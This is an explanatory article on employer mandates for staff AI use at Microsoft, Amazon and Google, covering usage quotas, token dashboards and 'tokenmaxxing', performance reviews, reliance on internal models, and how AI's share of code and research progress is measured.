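# Workplace mandates for staff use of AI tools at frontier technology companies

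## What a workplace AI mandate is and how these ones became known

A workplace AI mandate is an employer's expectation that its staff use artificial intelligence tools in their work. It can range from a chief executive's encouragement to a monthly quota with fines. Since 2025 such mandates have spread through the large technology companies, including several that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Barth (2026), in *Google, Meta, Amazon*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that employers including a 300-person start-up, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce had gone from encouraging staff to try AI to tracking and enforcing its use.

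Part of the pressure to use AI comes from company boards. On the WBUR radio programme *Why the tech world is 'tokenmaxxing'*, Brian Elliott, who advises companies on the future of work, cited a survey in which about 55% of chief executives feared that their boards would remove them if AI brought no real results within a couple of years. Companies that sell AI also want their own staff to use it because it is hard to sell customers a tool that employees avoid.

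Most firms that tell their staff to use AI buy it from a supplier. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic make their own, and their staff can use a model before any customer does. A mandate at one of these companies might therefore make its daily work depend on a system that the public cannot yet use.

### Tokens, agents and dashboards

The tools are mostly assistants and agents. An assistant answers a question or drafts a passage, while an agent carries out a multi-step task by itself. For example, an agent might read a company's code, edit several files, run the tests and correct whatever fails. Both run on language models, which read and write text in units called tokens. Tim Fernholz, a reporter at TechCrunch, told WBUR that a token is about a syllable, half a word or a short word. Suppliers charge by the token. A business plan might cost $20 or $25 a month per engineer up to a certain number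 of tokens, with extra charges beyond that.

When AI tools are billed by the token, employers get a count of who uses them and how much. Some show it on a usage dashboard, an internal page that lists consumption by person or team and sometimes ranks them. Employees who see their names there may start tokenmaxxing, or using AI more than their work needs in order to raise their count. Fernholz compared rewarding token use to judging a bus driver by how much petrol the bus burns.

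### Four forms of mandate

The mildest form is a stated expectation, in which a leader says that staff should use AI but sets no formal rule. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on a podcast that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Fernholz pointed out that Nvidia earns money whenever anybody uses a token. A review criterion goes further and requires managers to weigh AI use, or results achieved with AI, when rating employees. The consulting firm Accenture tied AI use to eligibility for promotion, according to *AI使用纳入绩效考核* ("AI use enters performance reviews"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

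A numerical target, or quota, sets how much staff must use AI. Huxiu described an internet company in Shenzhen that required its programmers to generate more than 80% of their code with AI, and falling short affected their quarterly ratings. Finally, a company can make AI the default tool, which employees use unless they choose not to. For example, a team might send all new programming tasks to an agent unless an engineer takes one back. Huxiu also reported that DingTalk, a Chinese maker of office software, went further and forbade staff to write documents or notes themselves.

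Employers freely combine these forms, which work in different ways. A quota requires counting AI use, and employees can inflate the count. A default applies whenever employees don't actively choose, without any measurement, so it may move more real work onto AI than a quota that looks much stricter.

The best measurement of what a quota does comes from outside the AI industry. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the queries that roughly 5,000 employees of a Chinese medical-device company typed into an internal assistant. Only 14.8% of them tried it in its first month. The company then required everyone to make 200 queries a month, warned those who missed the target and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. In the next month, another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time. It is unknown how many would have done so anyway,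 because the requirement applied to the whole company at once and left no comparison group.

Much of the new use was for show. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged near the end of the month, and 31% of queries either repeated an earlier one word for word or were unrelated to work. After three months headquarters halved the target. Branches adopted the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees on the lower target with those still on the higher one in the same month. The lower target cut use by 29 queries per person per month, about 30%, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90% of the fall. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

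Engineers at a frontier developer have better tools than this assistant and more reason to use them, so the 31% is not a reliable estimate for Google or Meta. But the mechanism could well operate there too, and it makes usage figures collected under a quota a poor measure of how much work AI is doing.

### How a criterion becomes pay, promotion or dismissal

Large technology companies typically rate each employee once or twice a year. A manager assesses the employee against a set of criteria, and managers then compare their ratings across teams, a step called calibration. The final rating helps determine bonuses, promotions and sometimes dismissals.

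*Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) describes the four rating categories in Meta's 2026 system, based on internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Meta expected to rate about 20% of employees "Outstanding" and pay them twice their base bonus. About 70% would be rated "Excellent" and get 115%, around 7% "Needs Improvement" and get at most 50%, and around 3% "Not Meeting Expectations" and get nothing. A few top performers could receive three times their base bonus. An engineer with a $30,000 base bonus would get at least $19,500 less for "Needs Improvement" than for "Excellent", and $25,500 more for "Outstanding".

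Because the company has a rough idea in advance of how many people belong in each category, employees are in effect competing with one another, and a criterion with little formal weight can decide borderline cases. A low rating can put more than a bonus at risk. In 2025 Meta cut about 5% of its workforce, targeting low performers. Elliott told WBUR that some companies refuse to promote anyone who does not use AI extensively.

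It matters a good deal whether employers judge staff on their use of AI or on the results they achieve with it. Employers want results, and some ask for them directly in performance reviews. Amazon asks employees to list three to five accomplishments from the year, according to Performance Magazine's *Meta, Amazon Push Stricter Employee Performance Standards*. But a manager has to judge how much AI contributed to an accomplishment, whereas a dashboard shows token counts immediately. Elliott says usage measures are popular because outcomes are so hard to measure that employers fall back on activity.

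### Whose model is inside the tool

An order to "use AI" doesn't specify which model staff should use. They may use a rival's released model, the company's own released model, or a company model not yet released to the public.

A tool's name does not necessarily identify the model behind it. The medical-device company built its internal assistant on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Even Meta, which makes its own models, gave staff a review-writing assistant that combined its in-house Metamate with Google's Gemini, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. A company can also replace the model behind an in-house tool without renaming the tool, so a mandate to use the tool is a mandate to use whatever model the company has put there, released or not.

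Two terms describe a developer's use of its own models. Dogfooding means having staff use the company's own product in their daily work, often before customers get it, to find faults. Internal deployment is broader, and writers disagree about what it covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserved the term for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, objected that this leaves out models that customers can also use but that the company uses for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code. Their wider definition suits the study of mandates better, because companies keep using their models internally after releasing them.

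Whether a model has been released also affects what outsiders can know about it and what the company could use instead. If Meta's engineers rely on a rival's released model, Meta takes on the business risk that the rival might raise its price or cut off access. But outsiders can test the model, other customers face the same risk, and competing products are on sale. A company's own released model is similar, since researchers can test it and customers find its faults alongside the staff. These checks are mostly missing for an unreleased model, because the public cannot try it and there may be nothing as capable on the market. If the developer discovers a fault serious enough to justify switching the model off, it has to weigh that fault against the slowdown in its own work. That conflict is why the question of dependence arises only for unreleased models. A model offered to a few selected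 customers still counts as unreleased, though some outsiders can then examine it.

Staff use of AI tools is common at frontier companies. Researchers there often start working with new models before the public release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop with participants from those companies. Internal models typically run as agents in research and development, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

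### What dependence means

Dependence is the degree to which work would slow, stop or get worse if a tool disappeared. It is only partly a matter of heavy use. An employee who pastes the same query 200 times to meet a quota has high measured use but does not depend on the tool, while a team that runs one short AI check before each software release may use few tokens but be unable to release anything without it. Judging a real case requires knowing how much of the work passes through the tool, what could replace it, and whether people can still do the work themselves.

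Token counts are the easiest way to measure the amount of work, and probably the worst. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed other measures, including staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. Delaney and colleagues suggested comparing how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designs and codes with how much goes to experiments that people design and code.

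How easily a company could replace an unreleased model depends on how much better it is than the next best tool. If the model became unavailable, staff could go back to the company's latest public model or buy a competitor's. The company would lose a little speed if those were nearly as good, but it would have to stop any tasks that only the unreleased model could do.

Doing the work without AI requires enough people who still have the skill. An engineer at a large technology company told WBUR, which withheld her name, that she rarely writes code any more and spends her time checking what AI has written. She could presumably go back to writing it herself, but a company that has cut its staff or stopped hiring beginners would find it harder to go back. People could never have done some of the work at its present scale. One participant in the workshop that Toner and colleagues described had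 used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, the simulated tasks used to train new models, far more than he could have made himself.

A mandate most directly affects how much work passes through AI. It affects the other two more slowly and less certainly. A company can also become dependent on AI without a mandate if its staff prefer the tool.

### Where the evidence comes from

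Almost everything known about these mandates began inside the companies, and it reached the public by four routes.

Journalists obtained internal memos. A leaked memo is good evidence of what a company told its staff on a given date, but weak evidence of what managers then did and no evidence of whether the company later changed its mind. Companies that reply to press questions tend to confirm the general policy without giving its terms. When asked about its new approach to reviews, Meta answered that AI use was well known to be a priority, HR Grapevine (2025) reported. Repeated reporting can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Barth relied on the Wall Street Journal, and Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quoted the Washington Post, so neither is an independent source. Press accounts establish that tokenmaxxing happens but not how common it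 is, as Gong and colleagues observed.

Executives' posts and interviews are on the record and easy to attribute, but they are also addressed to investors, customers and recruits. Huxiu reported that Luo Fuli, who leads work on large models at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. The remark is clear evidence of what she wanted from her team, but it doesn't establish whether anyone lost a job over it.

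The companies' research posts contain the information outsiders most need, such as how much code AI writes or which model staff were using. But the company chooses the measure, the sample and when to publish. Toner and colleagues described the public evidence on AI's role in AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Charnock and colleagues agreed that such reports are hard to verify, but thought developers have little incentive to mislead, since a published record can be held against them later. Outside checks have begun, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Such an assessment can test what a model might do, but it doesn't measure how much staff would miss the model if they lost it.

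Court filings are the newest source and the easiest to misread, because a complaint records what plaintiffs allege, and they may be wrong. Ortutay and Olson (2026) reported in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000 layoffs* that the employees sued in July 2026, alleging that the company had used token-usage dashboards, among other data, to choose whom to dismiss. Meta replied that people made the decisions, and in court it denied treating AI use as a basis for layoffs or performance reviews. That denial is hard to reconcile with press reports such as Mann and Holmes's *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage*.

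The judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the dismissals. He accepted Meta's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. "They were not in the rooms where it happened", he wrote in a ruling quoted in Wiessner's Reuters analysis, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* He said he could change his mind if the plaintiffs found proof. The employees' contracts send the underlying claims to individual arbitration, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026), and those hearings are confidential.

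## Microsoft and Amazon: pressing staff to use the company's own assistants

In June 2025 Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer tools division, told managers in an email that using AI was "no longer optional" and was "core to every role and every level". Business Insider obtained the email, and later articles such as Davis's *'No Longer Optional': Microsoft Staff Mandated to Use AI at Work* (2025) drew on that one report.

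Liuson told managers to include AI in their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact", according to HR Grapevine. This made AI use a review criterion without a numerical threshold, so each manager had to decide how much was enough. Accounts differ on which tools counted. Davis wrote that managers should consider the time an employee spent using AI tools, including competitors' products. Kumar (2025), in *'AI is no longer optional': Microsoft makes AI usage mandatory*, wrote that employees would be judged on how often and how well they used Microsoft's own tools.

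Liuson ran one division of Microsoft, so "every role and every level" was not necessarily a rule for the whole company. Requirements varied from team to team, according to Business Insider text that a user reposted on the forum Communick News. Some teams were considering a formal measure of AI use for the next fiscal year, which began in July 2025. Windows Central described an earlier leaked document from 2025, under which managers weighed employees' contributions to the company's AI efforts. This differs from measuring AI use, since an engineer can help build an AI product but rarely use one.

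HR Grapevine reported concern at Microsoft that its own staff were slow to take up Copilot, and this concern seems to have prompted the email. Microsoft uses the Copilot name for both a general assistant and GitHub Copilot, a coding tool from Liuson's division.

### From a proposed metric to dashboards

Microsoft does not appear to have adopted a company-wide measure of AI use in its reviews. It overhauled the review system in 2026. In *'Retired': Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer feedback tool*, Chowdhury (2026) listed the main changes as a simpler five-level rating scale, more emphasis on separating strong performers from weak ones, and the end of a tool for collecting colleagues' feedback. She mentioned no AI measure. Individual teams may have gone ahead with their own AI measures, and managers could still weigh AI use informally, as Liuson had asked.

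Since January 2026, Microsoft has had an internal leaderboard of the employees who use the most AI tokens, Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Some of the highest-ranking engineers, who had generally written little code before, were in the top five, and vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20.

A software engineer at the company told Orosz about other dashboards, which tracked each person's AI use and the percentage of code that AI had written. The engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, admitted to tokenmaxxing. The engineer asked the AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, which took ten times as long, and had it build a prototype of a feature that nobody wanted, asked for a few changes and threw the result away. The engineer also gave the agent tasks that would have been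 much faster by hand, and watched it fail.

This is one anonymous account, so it can't show how common the practice was, but it does explain the engineer's motive. The engineer had no interest in topping the leaderboard and only wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". A visible count and a general belief that managers cared about it were enough to create that worry, without a quota or formal metric.

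By November 2026, a group of current and former employees had circulated an open letter signed "concerned Microsoft workers". They wrote that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse", as quoted by Kerr (2026) in *"Joyless and demoralizing:" Microsoft workers share damning open letter*. According to Kanchwala, in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'*, the signatories described pressure to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training and no reason given except speed. They said staff lost time learning new tools, repairing poor AI output and withdrawing features that did not work. They also asked Microsoft to stop tying AI use to rewards or reprimands. If they are right, at least some managers were rewarding or reprimanding staff over their AI use, with or without a formal metric.

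### Claude Code and the token budgets

In December 2025 Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About five months later it began cancelling most of the Claude Code licences in its Experiences and Devices group, which makes Windows, Outlook, Teams and Surface computers. Engineers there had until the end of June 2026 to move to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own command-line coding agent.

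Microsoft's official reason for replacing Claude Code with Copilot CLI was to consolidate on one tool, The Decoder reported, but people familiar with the decision said that saving money before the fiscal year ended was a major factor. Engineers who had done what their managers wanted and found an AI tool they liked had to switch to Copilot CLI, which still lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular with staff.

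Costs soon became the main concern. In June Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged that his teams were using the most powerful models for trivial tasks, according to Clubic's *Après avoir poussé l'IA partout, Microsoft demande désormais de l'utiliser moins* (2026) ("After pushing AI everywhere, Microsoft now asks staff to use it less"). From July every division had a token budget. In August Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president, emailed staff to explain the new rules, according to *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* by 404 Media, which obtained the email. Engineers' tools would now use a cheaper model unless the engineers chose another.

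Employees could track their own spending on a dashboard. Microsoft set no target for individuals, but told staff in its guidance that many engineers spent between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a month, according to ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on 'tokenmaxxing'*. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reported that the heaviest users spent $10,000 to $28,000 a month, compared with a median of about $300. TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* quoted an anonymous employee who called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft could not afford unlimited AI use by its own staff.

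The mandate continued under the budgets. Parikh wrote that Microsoft was still "AI-first", and nobody has reported that Liuson's instruction to managers was withdrawn. Engineers could now attract attention for spending too much on AI as well as for using it too little.

### Amazon makes Kiro the recommended tool

Amazon's managers were pressing engineers to use AI before the company had its own coding agent to promote. In May 2025, TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* summarised a New York Times report in which engineers described shorter deadlines and teams half their former size that had to deliver the same amount of code. The engineers were then using Microsoft's Copilot as well as Amazon's assistants.

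In July 2025 Amazon released Kiro, a tool whose AI agents help plan and write software. That November two senior vice-presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told staff in a memo that Kiro was now the "recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon". The company would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to support additional ones, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon confirmed the memo was genuine.

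Amazon backed its recommendation with approval rules. Engineers needed formal permission to use Claude Code on production code, the code that runs Amazon's live services. In February 2026, nearly 1,500 employees endorsed a request on an internal forum to approve it for wider use, according to Villpress, citing a Business Insider report. Some thought Claude Code was better for complex work, and others said the restrictions slowed them down.

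The most damaging objection was probably commercial. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) pointed out, and it sells Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, AWS. Engineers were supposed to recommend Claude Code to customers but could not freely use it themselves. One employee wrote that customers would wonder why they should rely on a product that Amazon had not cleared for its own staff, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

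Later in 2026 Amazon gave way and opened both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to its staff. Futurism reported that a spokesperson said teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of engineers relied on it. Amazon chose that figure and released it at an awkward moment, and it doesn't measure how many of those engineers also used a rival's tool or would have preferred to. The change seems to have lasted. In a job advertisement online in August 2026, Amazon described a team that builds internal tools, tests them with both Kiro and Claude Code, and checks "adoption dashboards" to see how each release is doing.

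### How Amazon counts AI use

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* attributed the figure to the Financial Times. This is a low bar for an individual, since a single request each week would presumably count. The target measures how widely AI has spread, and a company could meet it while most of the work went on as before.

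Employees also competed on Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard of activity on Kiro. Some set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it, and Amazon paid for the computing. The company closed Kirorank in May 2026. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Treadwell telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code and ignores their token totals.

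Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told staff their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway. One spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools.

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a revised guideline for its software engineers, with an introduction by Terk Terkowitz, one of its most senior engineers. He called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warned that turning them into targets would raise costs. He also gave engineers a way to decline to use AI tools. Those whose work gains nothing from today's tools should treat that as "a finding, not a failing" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*), document the reasons and take them to their manager.

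But Terkowitz kept the measures, and thought it "appropriate" to use them with care when considering an engineer's career or an organisation's performance. In his view, managers should find out why people around the 10th percentile use AI so little, and check that those around the 90th percentile deliver correspondingly more. Tilo noted that the guideline leaves open whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions, so engineers who read that low users are "falling behind" may still worry about their careers.

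Terkowitz's main argument for keeping the measures is that they have "correlated well" with the results Amazon cares about. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the tools improved those results, because strong teams may adopt new tools earlier and would have delivered more anyway. Some of the output measures, such as the number of code changes, also rise almost automatically when an agent writes the code. Amazon could separate these explanations by giving a tool to some teams later than others and comparing them, but it has published no such comparison.

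### The seller's interest and the executives' reasons

Both companies sell the tools they pressed their staff to use, and both were behind in the market. In 2025 Microsoft's general Copilot assistant had about 33 million active users, compared with about 400 million for ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer's *'AI is no longer optional': Microsoft is allegedly pressuring employees*. GitHub Copilot faced growing competition from Cursor, a start-up's coding tool. A company that is behind benefits from having tens of thousands of programmers try its product every day and report faults. It also needs to be able to tell customers that its own engineers use the product.

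Amazon's executives were fairly open about wanting staff to help improve Kiro. "To make these experiences truly exceptional, we need your help", DeSantis and Treadwell wrote in the Kiro memo, and they promised to use engineers' feedback to "aggressively improve" the product. Reuters reported the memo a week after Amazon made Kiro available worldwide. By July 2026 AWS was also selling a developer agent, a security agent and a set of office agents, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

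Microsoft's executives talked more about how work was changing. Nadella's example is the team behind Cowork, an agent in the Microsoft 365 office programs. The team's 11 developers direct AI agents that do most of the work. "They build a software factory that builds the product", he said in November 2026 (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*). He may well believe the rest of the company should work this way, but Microsoft sells Cowork, so his example also advertises it.

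Nadella also connected this vision to staffing. In October Microsoft had offered about 60,000 employees money to leave voluntarily, and it expected fewer than 5% to accept. Asked about the offer, he said that not every part of the company had "got the memo" on AI, and that people who felt stuck in their team could "vote with your feet". He would not rule out AI as a reason for later layoffs, which gave staff who heard that a strong reason to be seen using AI, regardless of what was on the review form.

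The decisions usually fit both the commercial motive and the stated reasons, so they rarely show which mattered more. Moving engineers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI, for example, saved money and gave Microsoft's product more users. The token budgets are a partial exception, because a company that wanted only high usage figures for its own product would not have capped spending on it. Even so, the budgets matched Microsoft's sales pitch. In July 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, head of its Microsoft AI division, called token efficiency "the next big focus across the industry" in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026), and Nadella was recommending Microsoft's own, cheaper MAI models to customers.

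### Whose models ran inside the tools

Microsoft and Amazon owned the assistants, but other companies built much of the AI inside them. Kiro relied in large part on Anthropic's technology when Amazon began promoting it, according to the LexisNexis copy of the Reuters story. An engineer who followed the memo and switched from Claude Code to Kiro therefore still depended on Anthropic. ITPro reported that the cheaper default Parikh announced at Microsoft was OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

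No published account of either mandate mentions an unreleased model, though Microsoft develops the MAI models itself and could have put an early version into an internal tool without disclosing it. The public disputes were about Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot, all of which customers could buy.

Microsoft's experience also suggests that a company can use AI heavily without depending much on a particular model. Within about nine months, it gave thousands of programmers Claude Code, took it away from many of them and changed the default model for its engineers. Some disliked the replacement, but there are no reports that work stopped. Microsoft could switch because similar products were available, including its own.

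## Google: from encouragement to performance reviews

Google develops the Gemini models behind most of its staff's AI tools, so it could tell employees to use AI without making them depend on another company's model. Amazon's Kiro, by contrast, relied heavily on Anthropic's technology.

At a company-wide meeting in July 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said employees had to use AI daily for the company to move forward, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. Some managers then asked employees to show how they used it. Google said at the time that AI use was not a factor in performance reviews, but several employees expected these demonstrations to count anyway.

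Google set firmer rules for software engineers. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, emailed them that they should write code with the company's internal AI tools, The American Bazaar reported, citing Business Insider. The American Bazaar also reported that reviews were now directly linked to how effectively engineers used AI, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement. Job descriptions may explain the difference. Google had added AI use to the formal requirements of some engineering jobs, according to People Matters. A manager who rates engineers against those requirements will consider AI use even if the review form doesn't mention it.

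By February 2026 the pressure had spread to non-technical staff. People Matters, again drawing on Business Insider, reported that managers were encouraging them to use AI to draft strategy documents, analyse sales calls and find out what customers wanted. Some teams wrote the expectation into employees' role profiles. Two non-technical employees said their managers had told them explicitly that AI use would be considered in Googler Reviews and Development, the company's performance assessment. According to The Gentle Light, a news summary site, Google's position was that managers could decide how to evaluate AI use. AI use thus became a review criterion without a fixed weight, much like the one Julia Liuson had introduced in her division of Microsoft.

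Some sales teams also had quotas. Two sales employees said they were expected to use internal systems that record calls and take notes automatically, and some staff had informal weekly usage targets. Such a quota is harder to game than the Chinese medical-device company's quota of 200 queries a month, because the recorder runs during real customer calls. It is also a poor measure of skill, since the employee only has to switch the tool on.

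All of the February accounts are based on Business Insider's interviews with a handful of employees at Google, which has more than 180,000. The interviews show that some managers counted AI use and some sales teams had targets. The AI Report's headline, *Google Integrates AI Usage into Employee Performance Reviews Across All Departments*, implies a uniform rule that the interviews don't support.

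### Duckie, Goose and the approved tools

To protect company data, Google limited staff to approved AI systems, according to The AI Report. Using an outside assistant on a document or piece of code means sending that material to another company. Kacholia's email also required engineers to get approval before using outside AI tools for work other than coding.

Duckie is a chatbot based on Gemini and trained on Google's internal documentation, so employees can ask it how the company's systems and procedures work. Goose is a coding assistant trained on Google's technical history. Sales teams rehearse pitches with Yoodli, which simulates a customer with an AI avatar. A Seattle start-up makes Yoodli, so approved tools could come from outside Google.

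The AI Report wrote that managers can see how much the whole organisation, a department or one person uses Gemini. That gives staff the same reason to keep their usage counts up as the tokenmaxxing engineer at Microsoft had.

Training on internal material also makes Duckie and Goose harder to replace. Google's engineers work in a huge shared code repository with tools the company built for itself, and outside models have been trained on little of either. Without Goose, engineers could use an ordinary version of Gemini, but they would have to supply much of the background themselves.

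### The exception for Claude

Google allowed some teams at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to use Anthropic's Claude for coding, which caused friction with engineers who were limited to internal tools. Engineers at Amazon, which like Google is an investor in Anthropic, made a similar complaint when they wanted freer access to Claude Code. But at Google, the teams with access to Claude worked in the laboratory that develops Gemini, so the exception looked like a judgement on Gemini's coding ability.

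The exception weakens the idea that Google's researchers had come to depend on Google's own models, released or not, because at least some of them had a substitute they wanted to use. It also suggests that the mandate kept other engineers on internal tools when they might have chosen something else.

In April 2026 Steve Yegge, a software engineer formerly at Google, published a much broader criticism on the social network X. Citing a friend who was a longtime technical director at Google, he wrote that its engineers had adopted AI about as far as those at John Deere, the tractor maker. By his account, roughly 20% used agents heavily, another 20% refused to use AI, and the remaining 60% still worked with chat assistants or similar tools. He blamed a long hiring freeze across the industry, which he said had left Google with few newcomers who could show it how other companies worked.

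Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, replied that the post was completely false and clickbait, and that Yegge's friend should do some actual work. Neither man offered data that an outsider could check. Yegge relied on one unnamed person, who could know only part of a company that size, and Hassabis had an interest in defending his staff and his product. Google's figures for that month can support either man's claim, depending on which figure is used.

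### Counting code and counting changes

Google has published figures on the share of its new code that AI generates and the share of code changes that an agent completes with little human involvement. A code change, often called a pull request or merge request, is a set of edits that an engineer or agent submits together for inclusion in the company's software, and it may alter one line or thousands.

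| What the company counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New code generated by AI, Google | October 2024 | about 25% |
| New code generated by AI, Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Code changes completed by AI, DeepMind | September 2026 | 91.3% |
| Code changes made by agents alone | April 2026 | 7.5% |
| Code changes made by agents alone | September 2026 | 11.9% |

Huxiu, which reported both September figures, said a change counted as fully autonomous, or made "alone", if a person gave the AI instructions in fewer than three rounds and the AI did essentially all the rest. For the other 88.1% of changes, people still set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote central parts by hand.

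Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a new feature and it writes 100 lines. The engineer sends it back four times with corrections, then retypes five lines. AI has generated about 95% of the code, but the change does not count as autonomous. If the whole company worked this way, it could truthfully report that AI generated 95% of its code and that none of its changes were autonomous.

The number of rounds is only a rough guide to how much a person contributed. If an engineer spends a morning writing a detailed specification and submits it as a single instruction, the resulting change could count as autonomous even though the engineer did most of the thinking. Typing "go on" three times would disqualify a change even if the agent had worked it out without help. Counting changes also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new system, so the 11.9% could consist largely of small, routine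 jobs.

Google's figures for the share of its code generated by AI are also hard to compare. In June 2024 Google wrote on its research blog that AI code completion supplied about half of the characters in its code. It calculated this share by dividing the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed by hand, excluding pasted text. Four months later Pichai put the AI share of new code at a little over a quarter. AI use presumably did not halve in that time, so the two figures must have been calculated differently. Early in 2026 Google's finance chief said that agents wrote roughly half of the company's code and that engineers then reviewed it, according to Particle.news' *Big Tech Starts Scoring Staff on AI Use*. This figure must include code from agents working under close direction, since agents working alone made only 7.5% of changes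 in April.

There is also evidence that AI agents often fail at real work when left to themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares Google's internal data with forecasts based on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. It uses the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. At an 80% success rate, a projection from benchmarks gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 177 times the horizon in Google's data, which works out to about nine minutes.

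Part of the gap comes from comparing Google's data with the best model anywhere. When Naam used a benchmark estimate matched to the model, the ratio fell to 41, which is still very large. He argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible as stated, an objection he discusses in his article. Even so, a short horizon helps explain why engineers who let AI write nearly all their code still step in on most changes.

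The two measures reflect different aspects of dependence on AI. The share of generated code indicates how much work people or another tool would have to take over if the AI were withdrawn. The share of autonomous changes indicates how much work goes through with little human attention, and so how quickly engineers might lose touch with their own code. In September 2026 DeepMind used AI in nearly all of its code changes, but people were closely involved in almost nine out of ten. Its engineers could probably have carried on without AI, though much more slowly. The autonomous share had grown by more than half in five months, so this may not remain true for long.

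### What DeepMind found about its own progress

In October 2026, when DeepMind assessed the risks of Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, it examined whether having AI do so much of the programming helps a laboratory improve its models faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

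"End-to-end" means the whole process of producing a better model, from idea through code and experiments to training and testing. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that DeepMind tracked this process with an internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate. If AI were speeding up research overall, the index should climb more steeply from one model to the next.

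A capability index puts models on a single scale even though no one test suits them all, because an easy test cannot separate strong models and a hard one cannot separate weak ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a public index from a research group, shows how this can work. Epoch's method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

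1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one far above it should score close to 100%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that were tested on both models' benchmarks.

Such an index is too imprecise to show a small change of pace quickly. Epoch estimates a score of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. One model above the trend line could be a chance result, a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and only the scores of later models can show which.

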